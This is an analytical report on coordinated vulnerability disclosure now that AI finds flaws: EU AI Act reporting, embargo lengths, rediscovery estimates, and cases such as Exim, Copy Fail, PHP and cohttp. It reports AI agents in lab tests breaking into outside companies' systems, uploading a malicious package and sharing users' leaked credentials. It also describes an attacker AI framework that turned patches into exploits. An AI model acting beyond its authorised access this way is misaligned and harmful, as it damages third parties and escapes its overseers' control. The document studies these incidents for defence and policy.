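The AI Act puts a reporting duty on the company that built the agent. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have extra obligations, including tracking and reporting serious incidents, according to the law-firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and sometimes to national authorities.

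A break-in during a test may not count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law, but doesn't mention hacking. The EU's voluntary code of practice from July 2025 does cover serious cybersecurity breaches involving a company's model, and gives companies that signed it five days to make a first report.

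The AI Act's reporting duty suits accidents better than the CRA's because it doesn't depend on malice and applies to the AI company, which has the evidence. But the company could meet this duty by reporting to the AI Office without telling the software's maker, who would need to fix the bug, or the owner of the affected system.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, as a Commission official confirmed on 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public two days after its 19 July alert, so it probably briefed the Commission within about two days of detection. That is quick by any of the standards above, though the break-in had ended almost a week before the alert.

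The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

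As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was "currently assessing the replies". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter expected the Commission to open proceedings in December or January. They also said that the Commission had asked whether the agents hit any EU-based organisations. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

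The main legal dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers argue covers internal testing. OpenAI has a plausible case because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype it never intended to release. But GPT‑5.6 Sol, which people outside OpenAI were using, was also involved. Bloomberg's sources suggested another way around the exemption, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

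The requests can still have consequences for a provider despite the exemption. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider can be fined just for giving incomplete or misleading answers, and that the Office can go on to evaluate a model directly and ask for its source code. But if the exemption covers laboratory tests, an accident might fall under neither law. The CRA would exclude it because nobody was malicious, and the AI Act because the company was doing research.

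### Telling the owners of affected systems

Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models in August, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. These dates show when the public learned of the incidents, but they are weak evidence of when the owners did. Foo reports that the Commission knew about Anthropic's incidents before the public did, but does not give the date on which Anthropic notified the three companies.

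The date the owner is notified matters most for limiting the damage. An owner who knows about an intrusion can change passwords, preserve logs and look for stolen data, and much of that gets harder as time passes. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself before OpenAI identified the link and informed it on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. A smaller company might have noticed nothing and depended entirely on OpenAI's notice.

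European data protection law adds a practical reason to notify the owners of affected systems quickly. An organisation that loses control of personal data generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to inform its regulator, but it can't do that or warn its customers until it knows about the break-in.

The CRA requires a software maker to inform affected users of an exploited flaw, so the owner of an affected system may hear from the maker. This route is unreliable because the maker may not know whose server the agent entered, and many intrusions involve no product flaw. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Repositories are meant to accept uploads, so such an act needs no unknown flaw, and there may be no maker to notify. The repository's operator and anyone who had downloaded the package would still need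 a warning. When an intrusion does involve an unknown flaw, the maker also needs to be notified, but that doesn't make notifying the owner less urgent.

The list of people to notify can be long. On 10 July one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Each of those users had their own reason to want to know, separate from Hugging Face's. So did the owners of six other exposed credentials, which agents had used on 26 May to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion. Even so, if someone had traced it at the time and told Hugging Face, the company would have known more than six weeks before the break-in that OpenAI's agents were using its customers' accounts.

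The first notice should give the owner the times and network addresses involved, the accounts the agent used, the data it copied and where the copies are now. It should also state whether the agent still has access and name an engineer the owner can reach by phone. The notice doesn't need to explain the flaw, and it can usually leave out the details that an embargo protects. The operator can send it before knowing whether the flaw was new.

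Sometimes the operator has only a network address and doesn't know who owns the machine. A national CSIRT can often find the owner. It can also vouch for the operator's message, which helps because an email from a stranger claiming that an AI has broken into the recipient's servers, and asking them to change their passwords at once, looks very much like a scam.

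## Setting the embargo

An operator can warn the owner of a hacked server without explaining the flaw its agent used. The finder and the software maker then have to decide how long to keep that explanation secret.

An embargo gives the maker time to build and test a fix. But if someone else finds the flaw during that time, users can't protect themselves, because nobody has told them about it. If the embargo ends before the fix is ready, any attacker can learn of the flaw, not just the few who might have found it themselves. So the right length depends on how long the fix will take and how soon someone else will find the flaw, and the parties have to guess both.

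### The limits now in use

Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, did much to make 90 days the usual limit. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, a maker has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days. In 2025 the team also began naming the affected product within about a week of each report, without describing the flaw.

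Anthropic's limit is also 90 days until the end of 2026. After that, it will give critical and high-severity flaws 30 days and all others 45. The shorter limit covers the flaws that would do the most damage if an attacker found them first. A maker can ask for 14 more days if it is making progress. Anthropic may extend its seven-day target for exploited flaws once, by another seven days, but a maker can't avoid the target by rating the flaw as minor.

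OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed time limit on the embargo. After one of its security engineers has reviewed the report, OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent before publishing. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of exploitation, or if the maker doesn't respond or is unlikely to act. When it announced the policy in June 2025, OpenAI argued that its models would find increasingly complex bugs, which might take longer to fix. That may still be true, but the argument leaves out the chance that someone else's model will find the bug while the maker works on it.

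Linux distributors share advance warnings on a private mailing list run by the security project Openwall, with a maximum embargo of 14 days. Most embargoes are shorter. According to Openwall's statistics for January to July 2025, the 44 reports stayed secret for an average of 7.2 days, and the longest for about 20. Two cases from early 2026 show how much the timing depends on whether the fix is ready. OpenStack, a project that makes cloud software, brought a flaw to the list on 5 February and published it on 17 February, less than two minutes after the planned time. A group of flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security component, was due to be published on 3 March. According to Openwall's log, they became public on 12 March, slightly past the 14-day maximum, because participants were waiting for the fixes to appear in the main kernel source.

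Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, conceded on behalf of Openwall that a 14-day embargo might not always be long enough. Solar Designer gave the example of flaws in processor designs, which also affect makers of other operating systems who are used to much longer embargoes. Almost nobody had brought such flaws to the linux-distros list, which Solar Designer attributed partly to luck.

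For flaws that are not yet public, the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page allows a delay of seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, counted from when a fix is ready. The distributors instead count from the first message to their list, whether or not a fix exists. The kernel's security team therefore asks reporters not to contact the distributors until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

| Policy | Longest default embargo | Counted from |
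|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | Report to the maker |
| Anthropic, until 31 December 2026 | 90 days | Report to the maker |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if critical or high, otherwise 45 | Report to the maker |
| OpenAI | No fixed limit | Not applicable |
| Linux distributors' private list | 14 days | First message to the list |
| Linux kernel, for flaws not yet public | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | A fix being ready |

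Several of these limits can apply to the same flaw. If Anthropic reports a kernel flaw, Anthropic's deadline starts immediately, the kernel's weeks later, and the distributors' when someone writes to them.

### Whether AI-found flaws are already public

On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, asked on the public oss-security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with language models. Stanley worried that AI services might train on what people type into them, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot for help with a secret flaw could reveal it to other users. Stanley also thought that anyone who used the same tools on the same code would probably find the same flaw. Stanley's projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but Stanley wrote the next day that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

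Dahlman gave a good reply to the worry about training. Training a large model takes much longer than the 14 days that the distributors allow, and 90 days is probably also too short for training to be the main concern.

The evidence for rediscovery is stronger. Jacob Bachmeyer argued that a model will give similar answers to people who ask similar questions, so maintainers should treat the bugs it finds as publicly known. Clemens Lang reported that independent groups were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, saw duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall estimated that people had reported "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once. The invalid reports each contained different errors, which suggests that different people's tools are converging on the real bugs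 rather than repeating the same mistakes.

Bagnall nevertheless made one of the best arguments for continuing to coordinate. Language models also make it easier to build an attack from a published fix or announcement, so it matters more that everyone can patch at the same time. Bagnall added that much might depend on how people install the software. Some engineers spend their careers planning OpenStack upgrades, while curl updates automatically on their desktop computers.

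Dahlman objected to treating all AI discoveries alike. A flaw that a free model finds on a home computer is easy for anyone to find, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing is much harder to find. Dahlman also doubted that publishing early would produce fixes any sooner. It would interrupt maintainers who already have too much to do, and such interruptions are disruptive enough that projects should save them for real emergencies.

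The two sides partly disagree about what an embargo is for. Frequent rediscovery is a strong reason to give up an embargo if its purpose is to keep attackers from knowing about a flaw. But an embargo meant to have fixes ready everywhere on the same day can still be useful after a few attackers have found the flaw, because many more attackers can read an announcement than can find a flaw themselves.

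#### The Linux kernel's rule

On 6 May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI is public. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, quoted the proposal in a reply two days later. Torvalds called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list*. Reporters on a private list also can't see what others have submitted, so maintainers end up sorting duplicate reports of bugs they fixed weeks ago.

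Under the Linux kernel's current rule, anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public, even if they have good reasons to think nobody else knows about it. The security team says this is because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The one exception is the reproducer, which reporters must not publish. They should only mention that they have one, so that maintainers can ask for it privately. Withholding the reproducer slows down an unskilled attacker, but it may not stop one who has a capable model.

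Other projects have moved the same way. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed out that the makers of three major DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to share the kernel developers' view. But the rule sorts flaws by the tool that found them, when what matters is how easily someone else could find them. It also gives reporters who want an embargo a reason to hide their use of AI, and curl's experience suggests that many would.

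Releasing a fix immediately also puts people at risk if they get their kernel from a distribution rather than directly from its developers. In October 2026, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had no fixes for a publicly known kernel flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Anthropic said it had used the flaw to take full control of certain servers. The kernel's rule may not have caused this gap between disclosure and fix, but it makes such gaps more likely.

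#### Shorter embargoes and wider coordination

GNOME (2026), which develops a desktop for Linux, considered the kernel's rule "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers who might feel pressure to fix everything urgently. It cut its own limit from 90 days to 30 for issues reported from August 2026. It based the change as much on people's working habits as on AI. Volunteers outside a project's regular team sometimes fix a bug once it has a CVE number, which they can't do while the bug is secret.

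CPANSec, the security group for Perl's public library of add-on code, shortened its embargo from 28 days to 14. It accepts that AI-found bugs are in effect public, but thinks publishing them at once would be unfair to volunteers working in their spare time. Authors can ask for more time, and the group offers to help with patches. Some authors still disliked the change.

Red Hat, which depends on early warnings to prepare its own packages, defended the older practice. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argued that the speed of AI can't replace a process built on trust between people. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in more detail, arguing that specialists still have to validate the findings, judge their real effects, develop reliable fixes and advise the people who run the systems. This explains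 well why fixes take time, but it doesn't really answer Torvalds, because an attacker can have the flaw after two days even if fixing it takes two months of careful work.

Melissa Hathaway's call for reform, which Schneier publicised in June, addresses the work needed before an embargo can end. She wants national and international coordination, faster repairs, large-scale patch management and sustained investment in automated repair. If these measures sped up fixes, embargoes could be short without leaving users exposed. But coordination among governments and infrastructure operators would take years to organise, and it also means telling more people about a bug while it is still under embargo. Readers of Schneier's blog complained that Hathaway's article offered few solutions and didn't explain why defenders should have 12 to 24 months before attackers catch up.

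### What a rediscovery rate of one third would mean

Bagnall's estimate gives no period, so it can't by itself tell a maker how risky a particular embargo is. Suppose that a third of flaws are found again within 90 days, and that a flaw nobody has yet rediscovered is equally likely to be rediscovered on any given day. The chance that somebody else finds it within *t* days is then

P(t) = 1 − (2/3)^(t/90)

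This gives about 3% for seven days and about 13% for 30 days. These results depend heavily on the assumed 90 days. The table below repeats the calculation with a shorter and a longer period.

| Length of embargo | If a third within 30 days | If a third within 90 days | If a third within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 14 days | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| 30 days | 33% | 13% | 3% |
| 45 days | 46% | 18% | 5% |
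| 90 days | 70% | 33% | 10% |

Under the middle assumption, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery by about 20 percentage points. This helps if the fix is ready by day 30. If it isn't, the flaw will become public before it is fixed, whereas a 90-day embargo would have left a 33% chance that somebody else found it.

The risk of rediscovery also grows with the number of flaws under embargo. If a project has ten unrelated flaws under a 30-day embargo, the chance that somebody rediscovers at least one of them is about 74%. A maker with a long backlog should therefore expect some of its embargoes to fail, whatever their length.

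These are chances of *any* rediscovery, though, and the people who send duplicate reports are not attackers. If attackers found flaws at a tenth of the rate of honest researchers, the chance of an attacker finding a given flaw within 90 days would be about 4%. Attackers could also find flaws faster than that, and the duplicates wouldn't show it because attackers don't send reports. A high duplicate rate is evidence that a flaw is easy to find, but a poor measure of how many attackers have found it.

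The constant rate is probably the weakest assumption. When a company releases a stronger model, many people run it on the same popular programs in the same week, so their discoveries cluster. A seven-day embargo that begins just before a release could be riskier than a 30-day embargo in a month without one. Kroah-Hartman's duplicates within days and the kernel team's duplicates on the same day fit clustering better than a constant rate.

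Older estimates of rediscovery were mostly lower. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 zero-days from a private collection and estimated that outsiders had found about 5.7% of them after a year. At a constant rate, that is less than 1.5% in 90 days. That year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that people independently found 15 to 20% of them at least twice within a year. For Android alone, they estimated about 20% within 90 days.

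The two studies differ partly because they covered different kinds of flaws. People keep zero-days in a private collection because others are unlikely to find them, whereas public bug trackers contain many flaws that many researchers are looking for. Samba's figure of one third is closer to the bug-tracker figures, and it looks like a smaller change from the past when compared with the Android estimate than with RAND's. The 2017 numbers date from before language models could find such flaws, so they are useful as history but not as a guide to setting an embargo now.

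### Exim, Copy Fail and PHP

#### Eleven days for Exim

On 1 May 2026, AI agents from the security company XBOW found a critical flaw in Exim, a program that runs on many mail servers, and XBOW reported it the same day. According to Golden (2026), in *The Machine Found It First. The Machine Will Exploit It Next*, the maintainers acknowledged the report on 5 May, the distributors learned of the flaw on 8 May, and it became public on 12 May along with a fixed version.

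The embargo lasted 11 days, which gives a rediscovery risk of about 5% under the formula above. The distributors had four of those days to prepare. Under a rule like the kernel's, the flaw would have been public from 1 May, and attackers would have had 11 days to use it before a fixed release was available. The case suggests a short embargo is often enough when one responsive team maintains the program and the fix is fairly simple.

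#### Copy Fail and the distributors

Copy Fail is a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The security firm Theori, which named the flaw, found it with the help of its AI tool and reported it to the kernel's security team in late March 2026. The developers added a fix to the main kernel source at the start of April. Theori published the flaw, with working attack code, on 29 April.

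The case took about five weeks from report to publication, well within the usual 90 days. But nobody had reported the flaw to the distributors' private list, so several distributors learned of it at the same time as everyone else and had no corrected packages ready. The kernel developers expect the reporter to notify that list, but reporters may assume the kernel developers have done so. A five-week embargo can therefore protect most users no better than a five-day one if their distributors learn of the flaw only when the embargo ends.

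The disclosure came one day after Stanley's question on oss-security, and both sides could cite it as an example. The fix had been in public source code for about four weeks, so it is hard to argue that the flaw was still secret. But the distributors' scramble was what Bagnall wanted coordinated fixes to prevent.

#### Two months for PHP

The people handling two critical flaws in PHP, which by some estimates runs on more than 70% of websites, did much more to prepare everyone. Calif found one of the flaws in August 2026, and the maintainers released fixes for both on 21 October. The formula gives a 24% chance of rediscovery over roughly 60 days, and Wiz did find Calif's flaw, as well as the other one.

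Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, considers most of this process a model for how researchers and AI companies can work together, but writes that secrecy broke down at the end. Many sites went offline before the release as a precaution. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, report that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, saw attempts to exploit the flaws before they were public but was unsure whether any had succeeded. The attackers could have learned of the flaws through a leak, discovered them independently, or worked them out from clues in the preparations. Syed and Khan caution that the attempts aren't evidence that the attackers used AI.

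OpenAI, which led the coalition, turned the experience into a proposal for other critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, build a fix and test it. They also use the strongest AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, or a security company might write rules that block malicious traffic.
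3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP these included CISA, two White House bodies and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people to install the fix.

The maintainers decide who learns about the bug first. They are supposed to consider an organisation's role in protecting others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret, and to treat comparable organisations alike. Each participant gets only the information its job requires, such as signs of an attack to look for in network logs, or a working exploit for a company that has to test its defences.

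Letting maintainers choose who gets early access keeps an AI company or a government from favouring its own customers or agencies. It also gives a few volunteers a decision worth a great deal of money to large firms, and the volunteers may not know which hosting companies matter most. They will need outside advice, but the people best placed to give it will often want early access themselves.

Each new recipient adds some risk of a leak. If 50 organisations know about the flaw and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, which is more than the rediscovery risk for the whole two months. So it makes sense to notify most organisations late, as the plan does. Even small hints can matter, because, as Anil Madhavapeddy argues in the article covered by InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), AI agents can turn public clues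 into working exploits.

The plan doesn't fix the length of the embargo. The participants reconsider the date if attackers use the flaw, if it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if stalled repairs raise the risk to users. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long embargoes should be and how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks. Another open question is whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch machines they own or manage but can no longer log in to.

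### Weaknesses that no maker can patch

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, working independently and testing models it had not released, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security partly depends. No maker can fix such weaknesses by correcting code. Instead, a great many makers and operators have to move to different cryptography at the same time.

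The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they used, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

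The ordinary limits, such as 30 or 90 days, are far too short for the whole internet to change its cryptography. Anthropic's policy makes exceptions for findings that are exceptionally hard to fix and for findings that affect many projects at once, where Anthropic aims to help every maintainer respond before publication. The policy doesn't specify a number of days for either exception.

Withholding the details is easier to defend here than for a flaw in a mail server. Administrators can start moving to post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with the old kind, so the public can act on the warning while the method stays secret. Publishing the method would have endangered systems that can't switch for years.

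But secrecy is unlikely to last that long. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently, and they point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. From 5 December to the end of June 2027 is about 200 days. If the chance of rediscovery were a third per 90 days, it would be about 60% over that period, and if it were a third per year, about 20%. Those rates are for ordinary software bugs, and new mathematics may be much harder to rediscover. Still, other researchers will know from the announcement that there is something to find. An embargo also does not protect encrypted messages that somebody has already recorded and can decrypt once they know the method.

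Outsiders can't check much of this. The companies write that they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but give no dates, so nobody can work out how long the government has known or how long anyone else has been exposed. Telling one government first also gives its intelligence agencies a chance to use the weaknesses before other countries can protect themselves, which is the usual complaint about China's two-day rule. The US government publicly called for a faster move to the new standards, which is some evidence that it put defence first, but it would have had reason to protect its own systems whether or not its agencies used the weaknesses.

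The week also showed how badly a partial disclosure can go. On Monday, Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and it is unrelated to the withheld weaknesses. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for immediately speeding up the move to those same standards, while a separate government statement that day denied that there was an immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. The joint statement on Saturday made the situation clearer. It could have come out on Wednesday with the first warning, since the companies and the government were already discussing what to say.

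### What should shorten or lengthen an embargo

An agent's prior use of the flaw should shorten an embargo more than anything else. It proves that the flaw works on a real system and usually means that knowledge of it has already spread. The victim's logs and any files the agent stored elsewhere may contain the attack. OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and kept files with an outside company, so OpenAI could hardly be sure who else could have read about the flaws they used.

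The Artifactory flaw from June 2026 shows how much difference this would make. JFrog announced a fix 21 days after OpenAI's report. Under Anthropic's target for exploited flaws, publication would have been due after seven days, or 14 with the extension, both before the fix. JFrog itself argues that a maker who sits on a model's zero-day for weeks helps attackers. JFrog was working on the fix during those three weeks, but its customers were still exposed.

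When an AI agent has already exploited a flaw, it is probably best to publish a workaround within seven days, even if the full fix takes longer. Customers could then restrict access to the product or turn off the affected feature, without learning enough to attack anyone else. The operator might reasonably ask for more time if the agent used the flaw only on the operator's own machines and investigators have checked where its messages and files went. The operator shouldn't get more time just because the use was accidental, since that doesn't affect who else knows about the flaw.

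The length of the embargo also depends on how easily others could rediscover the flaw. The finder can test this by giving the same code to a cheap, publicly available model. If that model finds the flaw in a few attempts, the flaw is close to public, and it is hard to justify more than about two weeks of secrecy. If only an unreleased model finds it, after a great deal of computing, the software's maker can more safely take a month. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better prompt might have worked. Duplicate reports during the embargo and the expected release of a stronger public model are both reasons to bring the disclosure date forward.

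The main reasons to allow more time concern the fix. A flaw in processors or in a shared protocol may require several makers to change their products together, and a hospital or cloud provider may need weeks to test an update that a desktop computer would install overnight. Overloaded maintainers may also need longer, though helping them with the patch would serve users better than waiting extra weeks. The extra time protects people only if distributors get some of it. They got four days for Exim and none for Copy Fail.

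## Publishing the fix before attackers can use it

The kernel developers put the fix for Copy Fail in their public source code about four weeks before Theori announced the flaw. During that time, anyone who understood the change could have attacked systems that didn't have it yet. Open-source projects usually publish their code along with a record of every change, so an attacker can compare the code before and after a fix to see which lines the developers considered wrong. This comparison, or *diff*, may cover a few dozen lines in a program with hundreds of thousands. Attackers can also compare two versions of a commercial program whose source code is secret, but that takes more skill, and they have to wait until the vendor releases the fix.

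### Who controls each part of the patch gap

During the patch gap, the maintainer has to publish a release, distributors have to package it, and the people who run the machines have to install it.

| Part of the patch gap | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From visible fix to release | Maintainer | MONAI Label: 34 days |
| From release to distributor's package | Distributor | sudo on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10: 22 days |
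| From package to installation | Whoever runs the machine | sudo: CISA confirmed attacks 69 days after Red Hat's package |

In the MONAI Label case, an attacker had exploited the flaw before the maintainers fixed it in their public code. That attacker therefore learned nothing new from the fix, but it could have helped any other attacker who read it.

Finders don't directly control any of these parts, but they can shorten them by supplying a tested patch and making sure somebody has warned the distributors, which nobody did for Copy Fail. A few software makers control all three. Google, for example, writes the fixes for Chrome, releases them and delivers them to users' computers, while the maintainers of a code library have no access to the machines that run it.

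These delays do more harm as attackers get faster. Suppose users take 40 days to install a fix and attackers take 30 days to turn it into an exploit. Users are then exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and users still take 40, they are exposed for 39 days.

### Sixteen days in the cohttp case

OCaml programs use the cohttp library to send and receive web pages. In August 2026, Sapphire Livingstone used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to find a flaw in cohttp that could let outsiders read private files on a server. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the library, posted the proposed fix publicly so that more people could check it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that within about ten minutes somebody was probing Madhavapeddy's own web server for that kind of flaw.

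The dates up to the release come from the project's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) gives the date of the CVE record, and Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* lists the state of that Linux distribution's packages.

| Date | Event | Days since the fix became visible |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | The OCaml security team receives the report | −3 |
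| 14 August | Madhavapeddy opens the fix in public, and probes arrive | 0 |
| 20 August | The maintainers release version 6.3.0 with an advisory | 6 |
| 29 August | MITRE publishes the CVE record | 15 |
| 30 August | Debian still lists all its versions as vulnerable | 16 |

Three days from report to proposed fix is fast. The maintainers could have avoided the six days of exposure from 14 to 20 August by keeping the change private until the release was ready. Madhavapeddy wanted more people to review the fix, which is a good reason to publish it, but the release notes credit only three reviewers besides Madhavapeddy, and they could probably have reviewed it in private.

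Debian's delay was already longer, since it still had not shipped a fixed package ten days after the release. The late CVE record may have contributed, because distributors use CVE numbers to track their work, although the advisory had been public since 20 August. Even a Debian package wouldn't have ended the patch gap for everyone. OCaml programs generally contain their own copies of the libraries they use, so developers have to rebuild each program and users have to install the new version.

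#### What the probes prove

The probes show that automated programs were testing the server for this type of flaw soon after the change became public. They are weaker evidence that the change *caused* the tests, because scanners constantly try common attacks on every web server they can find, and this type of flaw is very common. To tell whether the change caused them, we would need to know how many similar requests arrived in the days before, and whether other servers received them at the same time. Madhavapeddy recognised the exact pattern of the bug in the requests, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule one out.

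The case for AI involvement is even weaker, because a simple script can watch public repositories for certain words and send a standard set of requests when they appear. Madhavapeddy calls ten minutes "quite long" for an automated attack, and very fast automated attacks existed decades before language models. Madhavapeddy doesn't report that any probe succeeded.

Madhavapeddy's own experiment is better evidence about AI. Before studying the patch in detail, Madhavapeddy asked Claude Fable to look for similar mistakes in the affected code. The model refused because of its security restrictions. Given the same task, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related problems, and Madhavapeddy's agent wrote a working exploit for a local server in under a minute. So someone with a good hint may not need the patch.

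Madhavapeddy's hint, though, told the model which code to examine and what sort of mistake to look for, while a rumour might give only the name of the product. In a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues that Madhavapeddy cites, an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when it had their CVE descriptions, but only one without them. Today's models are far better, so the exact numbers are out of date, but a description still removes most of the search.

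### Whether AI can recognise and exploit a fix

To use a public change, an attacker first has to notice that it is a security fix. Busy projects make thousands of changes a year, and developers often describe security fixes in the same terms as other corrections. Reading every change used to be too much work for most attackers.

In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026), Jeff Kaufman describes a quick test of whether models could recognise a security patch. Kaufman showed Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-Thinking 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one Linux change that was known to fix a vulnerability, without letting them search the internet. All three identified it as a security patch when they had the complete change, including the developer's description. When they had only the diff, Gemini's answer was a confident yes, ChatGPT's was probably, and Claude's was probably not.

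Kaufman ran each model once and included no ordinary changes, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have got a perfect score. The test therefore doesn't measure how often models raise false alarms, and Kaufman warns against using it to rank them. The results do suggest that removing the description makes a fix harder for at least some models to recognise.

An attacker could tolerate many false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 code changes were security fixes, and a model flagged 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it would flag 90 fixes and 495 ordinary changes. Only about 15% of its warnings would be right, but the attacker would have 585 changes to examine instead of 10,000, and could use a model for that too.

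In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had found attackers' AI framework on an exposed server, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). The framework examined patches for popular web software, wrote exploits for the flaws they fixed and ran them, all without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen such fully autonomous attacks on real targets. It now thinks attackers may prefer patched flaws to zero-days because a patch gives a model a limited amount of material to study.

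This is much stronger evidence than the cohttp probes, because Google found the attackers' own tools. It is still hard to tell how well the framework worked. The same server held victims' data, but it also held tools for password guessing and other simpler attacks, which may have produced much of that data. Riley doesn't report a success rate or a typical time from patch to exploit.

In late August, attackers were using two flaws in PaperCut's printer management software as zero-days. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, and the monitoring company GreyNoise believes that those attackers also used models to write their exploits. The researchers' result shows that one day can be enough to write an exploit, but the campaign is harder to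 interpret because exploits for these flaws already existed and the later attackers might have obtained one.

### How long users have in practice

Individual cases like these get attention because they are fast. Several organisations publish timing figures for larger numbers of flaws, but their measurements start and end at different events.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. It measures the time from the publication of the CVE record to the earliest known exploitation. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google Cloud's security company Mandiant, measures from the release of a patch to the first exploitation, so the result is negative when exploitation came first. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures from a flaw's publication to its listing in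 CISA's KEV catalog.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | CVE record | First known exploitation | Median of 80 days, first half of 2026 | 120 days in 2025 |
| Google Cloud | Patch | First exploitation | Mean of about −7 days, 2025 | −1 day in 2024 |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | Median of 5 days, 2025 | 8.5 days the year before |

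These measurements cover only flaws that are known to have been exploited, which are a small minority. In the first half of 2026, only 1.4 flaws entered VulnCheck's list for every 100 new CVE records. The measurements also leave out attacks that no one noticed. They show how soon the known attacks came, but not how likely a particular flaw is to be attacked.

#### Why the average is negative

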